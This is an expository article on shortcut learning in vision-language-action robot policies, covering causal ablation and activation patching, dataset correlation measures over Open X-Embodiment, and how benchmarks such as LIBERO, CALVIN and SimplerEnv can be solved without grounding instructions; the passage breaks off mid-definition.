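# Shortcut learning and causal ablation in robot manipulation policies

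## Robot policies, shortcuts and what a causal test does

A robot manipulation policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements of an arm and gripper. Most current policies learn from recordings of people performing tasks, and researchers score them by how often they complete the same or similar tasks afterwards. Shortcut learning happens when a policy scores well by relying on a cue that merely accompanied the right movement in the recordings, such as the look of a familiar table. Researchers can test for shortcuts with causal ablation, in which they remove, mask or replace one input or internal component of the policy, keep everything else the same, and measure any change in the movement.

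*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) opens with a policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, as it did in training. When someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy drops the soup on the floor.

In the earlier successes, the policy may have located the basket in the image each time, or it may have carried out a movement that ended where the basket had always stood. The result after the basket was moved makes the second explanation look much more likely, at least for the release. The grasp doesn't help decide between them because the can had not moved, so the policy would have picked it up either by finding it or by going to its usual spot.

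### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until it outputs the recorded command for the recorded observation. The plainest form of this is behavioural cloning, which minimises the average, over all recorded steps, of

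L( π(o, ℓ), a )

where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, a the person's action, π the policy, and L a measure of how far apart two actions are. The formula has no term for baskets or goals. If the basket stood in one spot in every demonstration, a network that finds the basket and a network that always moves to that spot reach the same loss, and nothing in the objective favours the network that finds the basket.

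Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a layout that many later models share. At each decision, the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and the robot's state, meaning its joint angles. Encoders turn patches of the images and pieces of the text into vectors called tokens. A pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, processes the image and instruction tokens. In π0 this is PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters that learned to link pictures to words before any training on robot data. Tokens exchange information through attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A separate module of 300 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's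 representations to generate the movement.

These policies output movement in chunks of several actions. π0 produces 50 future actions at a time, about one second of motion at its top control rate of 50 actions per second. Chunk lengths vary, and model sizes now do too. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters that predicts 16 actions at a time on a standard benchmark.

The action expert in these models builds a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards a plausible movement. For training, take a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

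A(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 this is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The straight path between them has the constant velocity A − ε, and the expert learns to predict that velocity from the mixed chunk and the observation. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions; the form here is the one in *ScaleVLA*.) To act, the model draws fresh noise and takes small steps of size δ along its predicted velocity v:

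A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δv

Black and colleagues take ten steps of 0.1. The starting noise is independent of the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through v. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later makes use of this. The noise also means that two runs on identical inputs can produce different movements. To measure the effect of changing one input, an experimenter should therefore use the same noise in both runs, as *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does in all its comparisons.

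A few models recur in the experiments. Grant and colleagues give the sizes and designs of several of them, and *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes how three of the models connect the backbone to the action expert.

- OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and no separate action expert. It outputs continuous actions by direct regression.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the 3.3-billion-parameter model just described.
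- π0.5 is its successor, with broader training data. Its action expert attends to the backbone's tokens at every layer.
- SmolVLA is small, at 450 million parameters. Its expert alternates between reading the backbone and exchanging information among its own action tokens.
- GR00T N1.5 has 3 billion parameters and generates actions with a diffusion transformer (flow matching is a variant of diffusion).
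- MolmoBot, whose developers rely on large-scale simulation for training, passes the backbone's internal states to the expert through 36 connections, one per layer.
- MolmoAct2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, released its weights, code and training data. Each layer of its flow-matching expert reads the keys and values of the matching backbone layer, which are the quantities that the backbone's own attention works with.

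Whether image tokens can attend to the instruction affects any experiment on these models' internals. In π0.5 they can, so the representation of a patch of table may already depend on what the user asked for. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so they encode the scene the same way whatever the request.

### LIBERO and what it counts as success

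Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built its 130 tabletop and household tasks to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations for each task. VLA researchers now mostly use LIBERO in a simpler way, training on the demonstrations and testing on the same tasks. Most published scores come from four suites of ten tasks each.

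| Suite | What the tasks ask for | The same across the suite | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate | The set of objects, including two identical bowls | Which bowl, identified by where it stands |
| Object | Pick up one item and place it | The kind of action | The item |
| Goal | Various actions, such as putting a bowl on a stove or turning the stove on | The objects and their layout | The goal |
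| Long | Longer tasks | Nothing in particular | Objects, layout and goal together |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share the same objects and layout, so the opening image doesn't show which task to perform, and a policy needs the instruction. In other suites, the scene alone may be enough to identify the task.

LIBERO defines success by the state of the simulated world. Each task has a goal made of simple conditions joined by "and". For the instruction to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it, the conditions are that the drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the quantity that a benchmark score estimates as

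J = P( G(s, ℓ) = 1 at some time t ≤ H )

where s is the state of the world at time t, G equals 1 when that state meets the goal of instruction ℓ, and H is the time limit. In practice an evaluator runs the policy many times, 50 per task in the usual protocol, and reports the share of rollouts (complete attempts) that end in success. No condition concerns how the arm came to be in the right place.

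That matters more because the test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes. Zhou and colleagues explain that a LIBERO test task keeps the instruction, surroundings, objects and goal of its training task and changes only the starting positions, by amounts too small to notice by eye. The scene file that Liu and colleagues print for the drawer task places the bowl at random within a square five centimetres on a side, so the bowl never starts more than 2.5 centimetres from the centre along either axis. A score above 90% on such a test is compatible with both accounts of the soup can. *APT* (2026), whose own policy averages 96.1%, accordingly treats LIBERO as mainly a measure of task completion under training conditions.

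When Zhou and colleagues moved objects or altered the tasks, policy scores above 90% fell to as low as 0.0%. That result does not describe the field as a whole in late 2026. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO rollouts and, with no further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes such things as layout, lighting and wording. Zhou's benchmark and LIBERO-Plus make different changes, so comparing their figures does not measure progress. But the results suggest that reliance on shortcuts varies a good deal between policies, and that evaluators have to test each policy for it.

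### What a shortcut is

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image and text models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. One case is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. In a toy example from the same paper, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or use location. All three pass a test on new pictures drawn in the same way. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and location, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location.

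The example shows why an ordinary held-out test set does not protect against shortcuts. Although it can detect rules that fit only the individual training pictures, it cannot detect a rule based on a regularity that the training and test pictures share.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, put the idea into symbols for robots. Suppose that a list of factors generates each observation x: object positions, the instruction, the camera viewpoint, the background and so on. Let u stand for the factors that determine the right action and v for all the others, so that the right action obeys p(a | x) = p(a | u). A policy π has learned a shortcut if its action still depends on v once u is fixed, that is, if

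π(a | x) ≠ π(a | u)

This can happen when u and v are not independent in the training data, because v then predicts the right action without helping to determine it. In one demonstration, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two sets of real-robot data, one pairing viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot then received instruction D under viewpoint A, it carried out C, so its choice of task was determined by the viewpoint, which is part of v.

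What counts as a shortcut depends on what u includes. A policy might respond to "butter" by reaching for where the butter stood in training, even if the butter has since moved. If u contains the instruction and the object positions as separate items, this policy does not count as having a shortcut, because it ignores the positions but does not depend on v. For a reaching movement, it is better to define u as the current location of the requested object. Once that location is fixed, the name "butter" adds no information about where the hand should go, so a policy whose destination still depends on the name has a shortcut. An instruction can therefore be relevant to a task and still serve as a shortcut within it.

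### Causal confusion

Imitation learning has its own form of this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives the unmasked image has learned to brake only when the light is on. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, but it is an effect of braking, so it stays off when the network is driving and has not yet braked.

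The telltale symptom is that more information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues produced it deliberately by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played the game. They also cite an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues that compared policies with and without the car's past path as input. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). An evaluator who relied on error on held-out demonstrations, the easiest available check, would have chosen the wrong policy.

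Their solution is to intervene. If someone switches the brake light on or off by hand, the human driver's braking does not change, so the light does not cause the braking. In the notation of causal inference, the goal is to find p(a | do(x)), the distribution of actions when someone sets x. This can differ from p(a | x), the distribution of actions when x is only observed in the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues needed to know what causes the expert's actions, but experts are expensive to consult and sometimes impossible to put in the relevant situation. Someone evaluating a finished policy has an easier version of this problem, because they want to know what causes the policy's actions and can run the policy on any input they construct, as many times as they like.

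### A location can be computed or recalled

Location was the shortcut in the picture of stars and moons, but any competent robot policy has to work out a location, because the gripper must close somewhere. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an object's geometry and pose as an example of what a picking policy should depend on, and a background texture as an example of what it should not. Evidence that some part of a policy represents coordinates, or that coordinates steer the arm, is therefore not evidence of a fault.

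The question is where the location came from. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* offers a compact way to put it:

G = V(S)

The semantic variable S is the object named in the instruction, the visual variable V is the current layout, which assigns each object its place, and the geometric variable G is the resulting target location. A policy that grounds the instruction locates the named object in the current image and acts on that location, so it computes G as V(S). A policy can also reach a target without using V(S), through a stored association M between cues and the places objects occupied in the demonstrations. The target is then M(S) if the policy recalls the place from the object's name, or M(scene) if it recalls a whole familiar task from the look of the scene. Researchers have measured both kinds of recall in VLAs, under the names instruction shortcut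 and scene shortcut.

When every object is where it was in training, V(S) and M(S) are the same location to within a few centimetres. As Zhang and colleagues point out, grounding and the shortcut lead to the same destination in familiar scenes, so good performance there cannot show which one the policy is using. If the object moves, the two locations differ. Suppose the butter was on the left in every demonstration but is now on the right, with a carton of milk in its old place. The gripper will go right, to the butter, if the policy computes its target, and left, to the milk, if it recalls the target.

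Removing the object altogether gives a starker case, because V(S) then has no value. Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing out of a scene and gave the usual instruction to put it in the basket. The arm went to where the bottle normally stands and closed on air. The target must have come from something other than the bottle's image. (This shows that recall was available to the policy. It does not quite show that recall governed the movement on the occasions when the bottle was there, since a policy could look for the object and fall back on habit only when it finds nothing.)

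A policy can compute one location and recall another at the same time, with the arm following whichever has the stronger effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that π0.5 does this. A policy can also compute the location for one phase of a task and recall it for the next. For example, the arm may pick up a can correctly and then release it over the basket's old position.

### Correlation, perturbation and intervention

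Evidence about which of these is happening varies in strength, and correlational evidence is the weakest. A high success rate is only correlational if the test scenes resemble the training scenes. So is an attention map that highlights the soup can, because it shows that certain weights are large where the can is, but not whether those weights affect what the arm does. Probes have the same limitation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see whether they can read some fact from them, such as which object the instruction named. A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Grant and colleagues, for example, could read the type of instruction from the activations of models whose behaviour barely changed with the instruction.

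A perturbation test is stronger. The experimenter changes one feature of the scene or the instruction, holds the rest fixed, and runs the policy again. Because the experimenter set that feature, a reliable difference in behaviour is an effect of it, which makes moving the basket a causal experiment. However, the success rate alone doesn't show why a policy failed. After the move, a policy might fail because it recalls the old position or because the unfamiliar picture disrupts it in some general way. The gripper's path helps to distinguish the two, since repeated returns to the old spot suggest recall, while wandering or stalling does not.

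Even a clean perturbation result doesn't show what happened inside the policy. If the arm always returns to the object's training position after the object is moved, the backbone may have lost the ability to locate it. Or the backbone may locate it correctly, but the action expert either doesn't use that location or gives it less weight than a position recalled from training. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these possibilities, which all produce the same movement. The repairs would differ, though. Better visual training might help a policy that can't locate the object, but do little for one that locates it and goes elsewhere.

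To separate them one has to intervene on the network itself. The most common technique is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Choose a clean input and a corrupted input that differ in one targeted way. Run the model on both and store the activations. Then run it on the corrupted input once more, but at one layer and one position substitute the activation from the clean run. The effect of that component is

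M(corrupted run with the clean activation) − M(corrupted run)

where M is now a number that summarises the output. For a robot, the clean instruction might request the soup and the corrupted one the butter, in the same scene, with M measuring how far the planned movement heads towards the soup. If swapping in the activation at the object's name turns the arm from butter to soup, then information at that position can decide which object the policy goes for. Another technique, the pathway cut, blocks attention from one group of tokens to another, so that information cannot travel by that route, and leaves the images and the words as they were.

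These methods also have limits. A successful patch shows that information at a position is enough to redirect the arm, but the same information may also be present elsewhere in the network. The results also depend on when in the task the experimenter intervenes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* patches only the first moment of each episode, when both objects are in view and the arm is in its starting position, so its patching results are direct evidence about how a policy picks a target but much less direct evidence about how it grasps. Patching also can't measure how often a policy fails when somebody moves the basket, which requires moving the basket and counting the failures.

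## Checking the data and the benchmark for available shortcuts

Before running a policy, an evaluator can check its training data and the benchmark for shortcuts. The data offers a shortcut if an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, predicts the task. The benchmark rewards shortcuts if a policy can score well without the ability that the score is supposed to measure. Neither check can show that a given policy took a shortcut, but both help the evaluator decide which features to vary when running the policy.

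### How robot datasets tie tasks to scenes

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, with over a million episodes, and developers have used it to pretrain many VLAs, including π0. It pools sub-datasets that different laboratories recorded with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing and colleagues studied 27 of these sub-datasets, a selection that several development teams had already used. They also tested three OXE-trained policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces the settings of two sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. The policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three reached for a can of Coke, which is a task found only in RT-1.

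To measure how varied each sub-dataset is, Xing and colleagues turned the first image of every episode into a vector with pretrained image encoders, did the same for the instructions with a text encoder, and scaled all vectors to length 1. They then computed

diversity = 1 / E[ exp(−t ‖x − y‖²) ]

where x and y are the vectors of two episodes drawn at random from the same sub-dataset, and t sets how close two episodes must be to count as similar. If every episode looks the same, the diversity is 1, and it rises as the episodes spread out. A matching measure of disparity takes x from one sub-dataset and y from another.

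Every OXE sub-dataset is much less diverse, in both images and text, than common image datasets such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a more recent sub-dataset designed for variety, is less diverse by several orders of magnitude, though the measure is exponential in squared distance, so the gap is less dramatic than it sounds. The sub-datasets also have very little in common. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs share any task. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The wording of the instructions also varies little. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the OXE datasets it covers are unique and fewer than 1% contain a negation.

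Images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, since phrases like "pick up" and "open" recur across sub-datasets recorded in different rooms with different cameras. Xing and colleagues suspect that this makes networks favour the visual cue. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the first update to a factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action. Doubling the distance between two sub-datasets' viewpoints, with nothing else changed, therefore roughly doubles the first update to the viewpoint's weight. It is only a hypothesis that the same holds for a large pretrained VLA.

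Visible clusters in a dataset can be harmless if they are unrelated to the task. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the images cluster because the lighting changed occasionally, but the tasks did not change with it, so the lighting does not predict the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved things around in the background over the weeks of recording, and the tasks changed over the same period, so the background does predict the task. CMU Stretch pairs different tasks with entirely different scenes. All three would look fragmented in a plot of the images alone, so an evaluator has to compare the clusters with the task labels.

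### Measuring the correlation

Take the object's position as the relevant factor u and the viewpoint as the irrelevant factor v. The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about u in bits, and the mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing one factor reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation by the normalised mutual information

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) )

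which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Take two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no positions and no viewpoints, and suppose that position and viewpoint are independent within each. Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from and nothing further about the position. Since the two sub-datasets are equally likely, I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of the position over the pooled data is the average of its two within-set entropies, plus 1 bit for the choice of set, and the same goes for the viewpoint. Writing C for the sum of the four within-set entropies, this gives

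Ī = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each set has one position and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero, so C = 0 and Ī = 1. If each set has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and Ī = 4/12, or about 0.33.

The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, and the value falls from 1 to 0.33 only because the entropies in the denominator have grown. In the more varied dataset, the viewpoint still narrows the position to four possibilities but no longer identifies the right one, so a policy that relied on viewpoint alone would fit the training data badly.

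To remove the remaining bit, the sets need to share values. Let K be the overlap: for every position that occurs in both sets, add up its probability in each, do the same for the viewpoints, and take the total. K runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared), and Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

If two of the four positions and two of the four viewpoints in the example occur in both sets, K = 2 and the bound is 0.2. The exact value is 0.1.

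The proof works if every shared value is equally common in both sets, a condition that Xing and colleagues do not state. Suppose both sets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but position 1 and viewpoint 1 each appear in 90% of the episodes in one set and 10% in the other. Then K = 4 and the bound is 0, although the true value is 0.32. Anyone checking a dataset should count how often each combination occurs, because a few overlapping episodes can leave most of the correlation intact.

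### Controlled tests of the data

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO-Spatial. They removed one of its two bowls, leaving a single target, and built two sub-datasets. One paired viewpoint range A with bowl positions A and their instructions, and the other paired viewpoint range B with bowl positions B and their instructions. After training on both, they swapped the pairing, showing bowls in positions B from viewpoints in range A and the reverse. People watched each rollout and gave it a shortcut score: 1 if the policy clearly performed the task paired with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous (for example, aiming midway between two places), and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, successfully or not.

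They tested π0, fine-tuned from its pretrained weights, and two policies trained from scratch, MiniVLA (a small VLA) and Diffusion Policy (which receives images but no instruction). When the viewpoints within each set were nearly identical and the two sets were far apart, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcut score and eventually brought some success. The shortcut score fell before success appeared, so a policy could stop following the viewpoint and still be unable to do the task. More bowl positions per set also helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this to Diffusion Policy having no instruction to indicate which part of the image matters.

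The experiments used viewpoint settings chosen separately for each model to capture the range in which its behaviour changed. The results therefore establish the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to rank the models and don't show how often ordinary datasets produce it.

In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with each task filmed from its own viewpoint, reduced MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings to zero. The formula accounts for this. When ten tasks are split evenly between two fixed viewpoints, the viewpoint narrows the task to five possibilities, and Ī is about 0.46. When each of the ten tasks has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint identifies the task exactly, and Ī is 1. Judged only by its number of viewpoints, the second dataset would have looked better.

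The real-robot test continued the experiment in which the camera viewpoint, rather than the instruction, determined which task π0 performed. Each camera had filmed 20 demonstrations with both a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. The target was always the tissue bag for the left camera and the snack bag for the right. With the cameras swapped, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, to link the two sets. After retraining, the shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75.

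If the third object supplied half of each camera's demonstrations, Ī between instruction and camera would fall only from 1 to 0.4. The shortcut score nevertheless fell to 0, perhaps because each camera now appeared with two tasks, so the policy could no longer fit the data using the view alone. But the test had only ten trials per condition, and it didn't include a policy trained on the same number of extra demonstrations without the bridging, so part of the gain in success could come from having more data.

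If recording new demonstrations isn't possible, editing the old ones may help. Xing and colleagues used an image-generation model to render each camera's images as they would look from the other camera. In the same test, this lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised the success rate to 0.55, a smaller improvement than the third object produced. They also swapped objects between scenes, using software that cuts the target out of each image, fills in the background, pastes an object from the other sub-dataset in the same spot, and puts the original object elsewhere as a distractor. On a real robot that had learned to put a banana or a watermelon on a plate, with a different camera and tablecloth setting for each fruit, the swaps lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In SimplerEnv, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68. Nobody has shown that such edits work at the scale of all of OXE.

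A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a policy will use it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint experiment with two LIBERO-Spatial tasks and more models. They counted a rollout as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. On the swapped pairings with the largest difference in viewpoint, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of rollouts and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never took it, but still completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. When they replaced SmolVLA's backbone with an earlier version from the same family, its shortcut rate rose to 45%, with large differences between training runs.

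SmolVLA's resistance to shortcuts also depended on the cue. When a real robot had to place a cup on the left or the right, the model took no shortcuts if only the cup's colour predicted the side, but it took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials if a towel in the background also predicted the side. The data can therefore show which cues to test, but not how a particular model will respond to them.

### When the scene gives away the task

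The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use a standard inequality to describe when a policy has any use for its instruction:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the policy has the image. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each scene is paired with a single task, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy can imitate the demonstrations perfectly while ignoring the instruction.

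The LIBERO task files are enough to calculate how much uncertainty about the task remains once the scene is known. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) does this for each suite. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, which leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In Object, each task has its own scene, so no uncertainty remains. In Long, two of the ten tasks share a living room and the rest have their own scenes, which leaves 0.2 bits on average. In Spatial, the instructions specify which of two identical bowls to take, but the starting arrangement differs from task to task, so a policy that recognises the arrangement can choose the correct bowl without the instruction.

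Lian and colleagues checked this by training a 4-billion-parameter VLA on all four suites with the instructions hidden. (This differs from giving a finished policy an empty instruction, which is a test of the policy and not of the benchmark.)

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

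The results closely match the success rates expected from the task files. A policy that picks at random among the ten tasks in Goal should succeed about 10% of the time. In Long, an otherwise perfect policy that cannot distinguish the two living-room tasks should reach about 90%. So three of the four LIBERO suites barely test whether a policy uses its instruction, and an average over all four does not show this.

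Lian and colleagues go further and argue that when the scene determines the instruction, a model cannot learn to depend on the instruction beyond the information already in the image. But the inequality describes the data, and shows only that a model doesn't need the words to imitate the demonstrations, not that it will ignore them. SmolVLA's behaviour in the viewpoint experiment suggests that some models use the words anyway.

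### A probe with no language encoder

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a general test for shortcuts in benchmarks. They call a benchmark "shortcut-solvable" if some policy can reach a comparable score without the capability that the score is taken to show. Building one such policy is enough to show that the benchmark is shortcut-solvable. They also call the policy itself a shortcut, though the term usually means the cue that a policy relies on.

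The probe has about 90 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of most VLAs. It consists of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures, and a small network that outputs actions. It has no large-scale robot pretraining, no diffusion or flow-matching module, and no language encoder. LIBERO and CALVIN use fixed public lists of instructions, so the probe looks up a learned vector for each task by its number. These vectors start out random, so they don't reflect what the words mean, and the probe could not respond to an instruction outside the lists.

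In CALVIN, the other benchmark on which the probe did well, a robot must carry out chains of five instructions at a table with blocks, a drawer and switches. The score is the average number of instructions completed out of five. On each benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared the probe with a widely cited VLA and with the best result published by spring 2026, excluding policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning.

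| Benchmark | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, trained and tested in scene D | 3.12 | 2.83 (DeeR-VLA) | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, trained in A–C, tested in D | 3.24 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
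| CALVIN, trained in A–D, tested in D | 3.87 | 4.09 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.80 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe came within a percentage point of the best published result. On CALVIN, it matched some well-known VLAs but fell well short of the best. The LIBERO figures are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each suite and reported whichever saved version did best on the test itself. They disclosed this and argued that the benchmark has no separate validation set and any entrant could do the same. If only the final version of each probe is counted, the LIBERO average drops from 97.6% to 95.1%, which hardly affects the argument.

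The probe receives the task number and scores 98.8% on Goal, whereas the model that Lian and colleagues tested without instructions had no indication of which of the ten tasks to do and scored 9.8%. Together, these results mean that a policy needs information identifying the task to succeed on Goal, but does not need to understand the sentence that describes it.

If a probe passes the benchmark, a high score does not prove that a policy has the capability, though the policy may still have it. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that somebody can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing does not prove that a person can drive, but plenty of people who pass drive well. Similarly, a VLA that scores 98% on LIBERO may understand its instructions perfectly.

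Jiang and colleagues also write that a score is evidence of a capability only if every policy that reaches it has the capability. This is stricter than necessary, because a high score is some evidence if capable policies reach it more often than incapable ones. On LIBERO, a small model that cannot read reached a high score after routine tuning, so a high score there is probably weak evidence. A low score is still informative, since a policy that fails under training conditions has some problem, whatever the cause.

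The probe's success also does not show whether it computes an object's location or has memorized it. With a good image encoder and two cameras, it could do either.

### Benchmarks that resisted the probe

Jiang and colleagues interpret the low scores on RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv as evidence that these benchmarks lack a shortcut. This inference is weaker than inferring a shortcut from a high score, because a failed probe rules out only the shortcut it tests for. Other experiments have found shortcuts in at least some version of each of the three benchmarks.

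RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with varied backgrounds, lighting and clutter. According to *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), the task can be identified from the scene alone, and removing the language input from a policy raised its success rate by about 2.7 points. The probe's 60% therefore reflects the difficulty of the movements more than any need to follow the instructions.

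On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task. No probe had to choose between tasks, so the lack of language cannot explain the 18.8% result. Lian and colleagues tested a different set of 24 RoboCasa tasks, using a humanoid robot at a table. Their model succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them.

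For SimplerEnv, entrants usually train on real recordings from Bridge, whose instructions don't come from a short fixed list, so Jiang and colleagues gave the probe a pretrained text encoder. It still scored 0.0%. But the benchmark does not restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues also recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator itself, with objects within a few millimetres of the official test positions. Policies with 22 million parameters trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts. The reported result for X-VLA, a 900-million-parameter model with broad pretraining, is 92 of 96. A high SimplerEnv score can therefore come from generalising from real recordings to simulation, or from training in the simulator with objects almost exactly where the test places them.

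A benchmark can be built so that the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. *MESA* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies the objects and their placement from episode to episode. When its developers gave π0.5 a random instruction from the benchmark instead of the right one, success dropped sharply, and the policy succeeded only when the random instruction happened to name the right task. The same check, with a strong policy and shuffled instructions, would be worth running on any benchmark before treating its scores as evidence of language understanding.

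### Objects that start in the same place every time

A policy may need the instruction to succeed on a benchmark but not need to look for the object. In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the standard test in scene D always uses the same block poses. Jiang and colleagues drew new poses from the training range and kept everything else the same. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell by 25 percentage points. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. Since the new poses were no more unusual than those in the training data, unfamiliar positions are not a good explanation for the drop.

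They also redrew LIBERO's starting states with the benchmark's own generator, and the success rates of three policies changed by less than a percentage point. The policies had evidently not adapted to the particular states in the test files. But the new states came from the same narrow range as the old ones, and in one suite that range is narrower than the documentation suggests.

LIBERO stores 50 starting states per task in files. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues) compared these files with the region where each task is meant to place its target. In LIBERO-Object the region is a 5 by 5 centimetre square, but a task's stored positions spread over at most 1.9 centimetres. In six of the ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 states. The ten targets cluster around two places on the table, 22.1 centimetres apart, with five tasks at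 each. The other three suites use their full regions.

To summarise this, Allada and colleagues define the placement radius of an object in a task as

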